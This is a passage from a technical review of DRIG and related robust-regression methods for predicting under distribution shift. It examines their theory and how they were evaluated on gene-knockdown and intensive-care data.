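If no data from the test environment are available, Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb leave γ to expert judgement, much as users of other robust methods must choose the size of the set of test distributions. Since γ multiplies the average excess noise in training, an analyst who expects up to three times that excess in a new hospital would set γ to 3. They suggest weighting the environments equally or in proportion to sample size.

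A common alternative is leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, which fits the model without one hospital, measures its error there, repeats this for every hospital and keeps the γ with the lowest average error. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses this procedure to choose γ for anchor regression and calls it a practical tool, under the heading "Selecting γ is difficult". However, the procedure minimises the average error, while anchor regression is designed for the worst case. Choosing γ from prior knowledge of the shift size is also difficult, because the best γ depended on how strongly ordinary regularisation shrank the coefficients as well.

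Both difficulties probably apply to DRIG too. Leaving out a hospital also can only test how well a model predicts under shifts of the size already in the data. If the analyst expects stronger shifts, cross-validation is likely to give a γ that is too small, which was the worse mistake in Example 1.

### DRIG-A: one weight for each environment

A new hospital often has plenty of covariate data before it has many outcomes. Bühlmann and colleagues give the example of predicting heart rates 48 hours after admission to intensive care, where the covariates arrive two days before the response. Records with an outcome are called labelled, and those without one unlabelled.

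DRIG-A uses both kinds to set γ and the environment weights. Only the products γωᵉ matter for the DRIG solution, so the method estimates one non-negative number aᵉ for each training environment. With Gᵉ for the second-moment matrix of the observed variables (X, Y), it chooses the aᵉ so that

J = G⁰ + Σₑ aᵉ(Gᵉ − G⁰)

is as close as possible to the second moments in the test sample. Differences in the covariate part count in proportion to the number of unlabelled records, and differences in the parts that involve Y in proportion to the number of labelled ones. The sum of the aᵉ is γ, and each aᵉ divided by γ is a weight. By Theorem 3, an exact match would make DRIG the best linear model for that environment.

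Even without labelled records, DRIG-A finds the best slope in both examples. In Example 1, the mean and variance of the new covariates determine α. In Example 2, DRIG-A succeeds only because X and Y shift in the same proportions as in training. If they shifted in opposite directions, the best slope would be 1.97, but DRIG-A would still give 2.17, because the second moments of X would be the same and the two cases could be distinguished only with labelled records.

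### DRIG-A+: a matrix in place of γ

With few training environments and many covariates, DRIG-A has too few numbers to adjust, and J may stay far from the test moments. DRIG-A+ therefore replaces γ by a matrix Γ, which consists of a block Γ_x for the covariates and a single number γ_y for the response. Given a reference environment, it minimises

E[(Y⁰ − bᵀX⁰)²] + Σₑ ωᵉ { E[(γ_yYᵉ − bᵀΓ_xXᵉ)²] − E[(γ_yY⁰ − bᵀΓ_xX⁰)²] }

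The paper states that Γ = γI, with I the identity matrix, recovers DRIG with parameter γ. But the factor γ is inside the squares, so this choice gives DRIG with parameter γ². Setting Γ = √γ I recovers DRIG with parameter γ.

Theorem 5 gives the corresponding robustness guarantee. In terms of the observed variables, the limit on the second moments of the test data is

G⁰ + Γ { Σₑ ωᵉ(Gᵉ − G⁰) } Γ

DRIG enlarges the average excess by the same factor in all directions, whereas Γ can enlarge it more in some directions than in others and can also rotate it. With Γ, for example, the limit can allow much more variation in one drug and only slightly more in another.

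DRIG-A+ first sets Γ_x so that the covariate part of this limit equals the second moments of the new covariates, using only unlabelled data. It then uses the labelled data to choose γ_y, the only remaining parameter. The formula for Γ_x requires training shifts in every covariate direction, and new covariates whose second moments are at least as large as the reference ones in every direction. A new hospital with unusually uniform patients might not meet the second condition.

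The natural comparison for DRIG-A+ is OLS in the test environment, or test OLS. Test OLS uses the labelled records to estimate the average product of each of the p covariates with the response, while DRIG-A+ uses them to estimate only γ_y and takes the rest from the training data. DRIG-A+ therefore has less sampling error but some bias. By Theorem 6, DRIG-A+ has lower expected test error when there are many unlabelled and few labelled records, provided that the products XY vary enough in the test environment compared with how far their averages have moved from the reference environment. The theorem requires more than one covariate because, with just one, γ_y can produce any slope and the two methods coincide.

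The result is weaker than it may sound. The proof yields a threshold for the number of labelled records below which DRIG-A+ does better, but the stated condition ensures only that this threshold is above one, so it does not guarantee an advantage with, say, 50 labelled records. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the training distributions and does not compare DRIG-A+ with ordinary DRIG.

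The simulations are more encouraging. With 20 covariates, 50 labelled records and unlimited unlabelled ones, DRIG-A+ had much lower errors than test OLS at every shift strength. In the ten-covariate study, with a test sample of 50, it also beat DRIG with the oracle γ. DRIG has only one number to tune, γ, so even the oracle choice cannot match the shape of a particular test shift.

The extra flexibility is a drawback if the analyst also wants causal effects. As Γ grows, the coefficients tend to γ_yΓ_x⁻¹b_∞, where b_∞ is the limit of ordinary DRIG. Even when b_∞ is the causal parameter, DRIG-A+ recovers it only if Γ_x equals γ_y times the identity matrix. With one drug whose causal effect is 2, Γ_x = 5 and γ_y = 6 would lead to a coefficient near 2.4, which may predict well in the new hospital but overstates the drug's effect.

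### A rival method that uses the test covariates

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, avoid a tuning parameter altogether. Their method, also called Generative Invariance, estimates two things from the training data: the causal parameter β and the covariance K between the covariates and the response noise. It assumes that both stay the same in the test environment, where it predicts

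βᵀx + KᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)

Here m and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the test covariates. The second term adds back as much of the confounded association as is useful in the test environment. In Example 1 with a zero-mean test shift, the slope is 2 + 0.5/(1 + 1.25α), which is the slope of DRIG with γ = 2α, so the method in effect uses the new covariates to set γ correctly.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua compared Generative Invariance with DRIG on simulated data with four covariates, an intercept and six training environments of 200 records each. They tested both methods on 100 new environments over a wide range of shift strengths and averaged the results over 100 training draws. At every shift strength, Generative Invariance had a lower MSE than DRIG with γ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100.

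Generative Invariance used the covariates of each test environment, while DRIG used only training data and kept the same γ for weak and strong shifts. The comparison left out DRIG-A, which can use those covariates. The simulation also kept K constant, as Generative Invariance requires, but did not construct the reference environment that Theorem 3 requires. The average covariate vectors of the six environments were drawn at random, so they span all five dimensions with probability one. García Meixide and Ríos Insua nevertheless describe the design as unfavourable to their own method because these vectors might not span all five dimensions.

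A rival method's authors designed this comparison, which can show that their method wins when its assumptions hold. It gives good reason to use the test covariates when they are available and confounding is stable. It cannot show which method is better when K changes, as in Example 2, where the covariance between X and the response noise rises from 0.5 to 1.25 at α = 10. It also does not help an analyst who must fit the model before seeing any data from the new hospital.

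The same authors also used data from SPRINT, a US blood pressure trial, to predict cardiovascular risk from age, blood pressure and body mass index. They trained the models on 19 clinical sites and tested them on the 10 sites whose patients differed most from the rest. The median MSE was 32.4 for Generative Invariance, 34.5 for the best version of DRIG and 36.1 for pooled OLS. They tried DRIG only with γ between 0.05 and 0.5, where it protects against weaker shifts than pooled OLS does, so we learn little from this result about how DRIG performs in the range for which it was designed.

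## Tests on gene-expression and intensive-care data

On real data nobody knows the causal coefficients, so researchers can only compare prediction errors. Most of the evidence on DRIG comes from one gene experiment, which the DRIG paper and the papers introducing two later methods all use. Xinwei Shen and Peter Bühlmann co-wrote all three papers.

### Gene knockdowns in human cells

Joseph Replogle and colleagues published the experiment in 2022. They used CRISPR interference, which reduces a chosen gene's activity without cutting the DNA, to suppress one gene at a time in human cells. They then sequenced the RNA in each cell to measure how active its genes were. Cells with the same suppressed gene form one environment, and cells in which no gene was targeted serve as the reference.

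Bühlmann and colleagues used data on RPE1 cells, a line derived from the human retina, and kept the 10 genes with the highest expression. One of them, EIF1, is the response, and the other nine are the covariates. The training data contain 11,485 unperturbed cells and 10 intervention environments, one for each gene, with 100 to 500 cells each. In each test environment, a gene outside the 10 is suppressed. This hidden gene can affect both the covariates and the response, so the test shifts may differ in kind from the training shifts. There are hundreds of these environments, and the team used the 50 on which observational OLS had the largest errors.

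DRIG had the lowest worst-case error, followed by anchor regression and then group DRO. DRIG's errors fell as γ increased, in typical environments as well as the worst one, and levelled off above about γ = 5. It also beat the other two methods in most individual environments, especially at larger γ. In a later run on the same 50 environments, Yang and colleagues found that DRIG reduced the worst-case MSE of pooled OLS by 16%, and anchor regression by 8%.

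Whether the guarantee at γ = 5 covers an average training intervention depends on how the environments are weighted. If all 11 have equal weight, γ only needs to reach 1.1. If the weights are proportional to the number of cells, the interventions together have a weight of only 0.14, so γ must be about 7.

### The choice of test environments and response

Selecting the test environments by the error of observational OLS guarantees that OLS will do poorly in them. It also removes most of the mild shifts, under which a large γ reduces accuracy. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb show this effect in an appendix. As γ increased, the error fell steadily in some environments, fell and then rose in others, and rose throughout in the mildest ones. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect would need the results for all the hundreds of environments. The selection affects the comparison between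 DRIG and anchor regression less, since neither method was used to select the environments.

The choice of response may matter more for that comparison. The team picked EIF1 because its variance was higher in every intervention environment than in the unperturbed cells, while suppressing EIF1 barely raised the variance of the other genes. This suggests that EIF1 affects none of the nine covariates, in which case interventions on it need not bias the causal estimates. However, DRIG can also learn more than anchor regression can from a response whose variance changes in every environment. Results with each of the ten genes as the response would show how much the ranking depends on this choice.

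EIF1 was the only gene that varied more in every perturbed environment than in the unperturbed cells. If any other gene varied less in one of those environments, and its average did not shift enough to compensate, the unperturbed cells are not a true reference environment.

The training data are also favourable to DRIG because every covariate received an intervention. That was not the case in the gene experiments by Kostin and colleagues, where DRIG could do worse than OLS.

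Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb also tested DRIG-A and DRIG-A+, the versions that adjust to a sample from the test environment. They pooled the 50 test environments into one and drew small labelled samples from it. Both versions beat every method that used only training data, including DRIG with γ = 10, and DRIG-A+ did better than DRIG-A. DRIG-A+ also had lower and more stable errors than OLS fitted to the test sample, though the gap closed as the sample grew. Pooling makes the task easier than usual, because the labelled sample comes from the same mixture of 50 interventions as the test cells. It also means that the error is averaged over the environments instead of measured in the worst one.

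### Artificial environments from one dataset

DRIG needs at least two environments. Yang and colleagues devised a method for data from only one and then combined it with DRIG. They assume that

Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ is the causal prediction function and the noise ε is independent of the value g₀(X). The squared error of g₀ then has the same average at every level of the prediction. Most other functions lack this property.

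An artificial environment consists of the same data with new weights, which depend only on the prediction. One such environment keeps just the patients whose predicted level is at most s. If the average squared error is the same at every level, the MSE is the same in all these environments. The method penalises departures from this equality:

T(g) = ∫ { E[(Y − g(X))² 1(g(X) ≤ s)] − MSE(g) P(g(X) ≤ s) }² dP_g(s)

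Here 1(·) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and P_g is the distribution of the predictions. The penalty is named CvM after the Cramér–von Mises distance between two distributions. The method minimises MSE(g) + λT(g). For any λ above 0, this sum equals the largest value, over all reweightings, of the MSE minus a term that increases with the size of the reweighting and shrinks as λ grows. When λ is large, some of these reweightings have negative weights, so the sum is an upper bound for the real ones, which have none. The guarantee covers, for instance, a hospital with more patients at high predicted levels.

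The independence assumption rules out the earlier dosing example, where illness severity links the noise to the dose. Recovering g₀ also requires that no other function with a constant average squared error makes predictions correlated with ε. This condition fails when X and Y are jointly normal and the least-squares fit differs from g₀. The least-squares errors are then independent of the covariates, so the penalty is zero and the method returns the least-squares fit for every λ.

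When there are several real environments, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty within each one, average the penalties, weighted by sample size, and add λ times the average to the DRIG objective. For linear models and γ ≥ 1, the combined objective is an upper bound on DRIG's worst-case risk and on the CvM objective. These bounds hold separately, so they don't cover a new hospital where both kinds of shift occur together.

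The penalty helps most in a simulation with two covariates, one that causes the response with an effect of 2 and one that the response affects. In training, an external variable shifts the average of the second covariate up or down by 0.3. In the test data, the response's effect on that covariate changes, and in two cases it reverses sign. The worst-case MSE was 13.85 for pooled OLS, 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression, 4.22 for CvM and 4.11 for the combined method, compared with about 4.01 for the causal coefficients. DRIG has no guarantee here because the causal coefficients in B change.

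The gap between DRIG and anchor regression is harder to explain, because the training environments differ only in their averages and the two methods therefore have the same objective in theory. Sampling error is a likely cause. DRIG also uses differences in variance between environments. In this simulation those differences are just noise, and a large γ magnifies them.

### Gene data with fewer interventions

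On the gene data, Shen and colleagues varied the number of training interventions from zero to ten. For each number they drew 20 random training sets of about 5,000 cells. The table gives the average worst-case MSE over the 50 test environments. All methods fit linear models.

| Training interventions | Pooled OLS | Anchor regression | DRIG | CvM | DRIG + CvM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
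| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 1.034 | 0.892 | 0.828 | 0.729 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

DRIG beat anchor regression in every row of the table, but it needed several interventions to do well. With one intervention, its error was 11% lower than that of pooled OLS, and with five it was 25% lower. This fits the theory, since each new intervention can add directions in which DRIG protects against shifts in the data. The rise in error from seven interventions to ten is about the size of the standard error.

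More surprisingly, CvM's error hardly changed with the number of interventions. Even with none, it was lower than anchor regression's error with ten, so most of the improvement over pooled OLS was possible without any experiment. DRIG had a lower error than CvM only with five or more interventions.

The combined method had the lowest error in every row with at least one intervention, but with ten interventions its lead over DRIG was only 0.011, with a standard error of 0.010. The tuning also favoured it. Yang and colleagues report each method's error at the tuning values that worked best on the test environments. The combined method has two tuning values and becomes DRIG when λ is 0, so with a fine enough grid its error could hardly be higher than DRIG's. In all 20 draws with no interventions, the best λ was the largest one tried, and there is no established way to find a good value from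 the training data.

### Learned features

CIRRL (causality-inspired robustness via representation learning), by Sola and colleagues, is the nonlinear extension of DRIG. It first uses a neural network, the encoder, to compress the covariates into a few features. A second network, the decoder, learns to reproduce the distribution of the covariates from those features, and a third pushes the features towards a normal distribution within each environment. CIRRL then subtracts the reference environment's averages from the features and the response, and applies the DRIG formula.

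The guarantee requires accurate recovery of the true features. These features and the response must follow a linear structural causal model with additive interventions. The noise and the test intervention must have elliptical distributions, such as the normal or the multivariate t. Any average shift must affect the response only through the features. Under these conditions, no other prediction function, linear or not, has a lower worst-case risk over the perturbation class.

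Sola and colleagues also ran a simulation meant to violate the elliptical assumption, using a chi-squared distribution, and saw no clear loss of accuracy. But their appendix describes a multivariate t-distribution, in which a chi-squared variable only sets the scale, so the assumption still held if they used that distribution.

On the gene data, CIRRL generally had lower errors than an ordinary neural network and invariant risk minimisation, particularly at larger γ. The errors levelled off above about γ = 10, and the median error rose slightly when γ was very large. The comparison did not include linear DRIG or anchor regression, so it doesn't show whether learned features predict better than the nine original covariates. The number of features was partly a matter of judgement, because no number was clearly best based on the training loss.

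### Heart rates in intensive care

On the second dataset, which is closer to the hospital problem, Shen and colleagues predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. They trained the models on 784 patients from the eICU database, with four US regions as the environments, and tested them on 67 patients from a Boston hospital in the MIMIC-III database. The 31 covariates are 17 clinical and demographic variables, such as age, blood pressure and the heart rate itself, and 14 indicators for missing values.

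No region qualifies as a reference environment, so the exact guarantee that relies on one does not apply. DRIG still had a clearly lower test error than anchor regression and group DRO over a range of γ, and neither of those methods improved on pooled OLS. DRIG also had smaller errors for the patients who were hardest to predict. Anchor regression may have done poorly partly because, with four regions, it can strengthen its protection in at most four of 32 dimensions.

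A test on 67 patients can't establish much. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, the measured MSE has a standard error of about 17%. Differences between methods are more precise, because all methods predict the same patients, but a gap of a few percent could still easily be chance. More importantly, the test patients all come from one hospital, so they represent only one of many possible shifts. The plots also show the test error for each γ without a rule for choosing γ in advance.

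The team replaced missing values with zero. Unless they had centred the variables first, a missing height would count as a height of zero, and a region with many missing heights would appear to have a very large variance in height. DRIG would then treat differences in record-keeping as differences between patients. That might be useful if the Boston hospital also keeps records differently, but the causal model does not describe this kind of shift.

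### Anchor regression on nine intensive-care databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, a much larger study by Malte Londschien and three co-authors, gives a better idea of what to expect from such methods in hospitals. The researchers used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted blood levels of creatinine 24 hours ahead and of lactate 4 hours ahead, as well as kidney injury and circulatory failure. They tested linear anchor regression and anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to an ensemble of decision trees.

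The team made predictions for each of six core databases with a model trained on the other five. They used three more databases only for testing because these differed most from the rest: one from a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, one from a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections.

For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the MSE by about 1% in four databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1% to 3% in three databases, including both Chinese ones. These figures assume a good choice of γ. Cross-validation usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which the team considers too small for the three most dissimilar databases. The Boston test, with 67 patients, would probably miss gains of this size, so anchor regression's failure there is weak evidence against it.

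A gain of 1% can still matter. The team also asked how many patients from the new hospital an analyst would need to train an equally good model on their data alone. For several databases, the best anchor penalty roughly doubled that number.

However, local data soon become more valuable than robustness. For most of the core databases, the external data were as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once an analyst had about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For creatinine and lactate in the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. With a moderate number of local patients, the best approach was to adjust the external model using their data, which is also the idea behind DRIG-A.

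The study did not test DRIG, and its results don't carry over directly. Outcomes were harder to predict for patients in some databases than in others, and these differences in MSE were much larger than the gains from the anchor penalty. Unequal noise has little direct effect on the anchor penalty, but it does enter DRIG's excess errors. It is harmless there if the noise affects only the response and the response affects none of the covariates. It is doubtful that both conditions hold in intensive care, because doctors adjust treatment to a patient's condition, and both the treatments and the earlier measurements serve as covariates.
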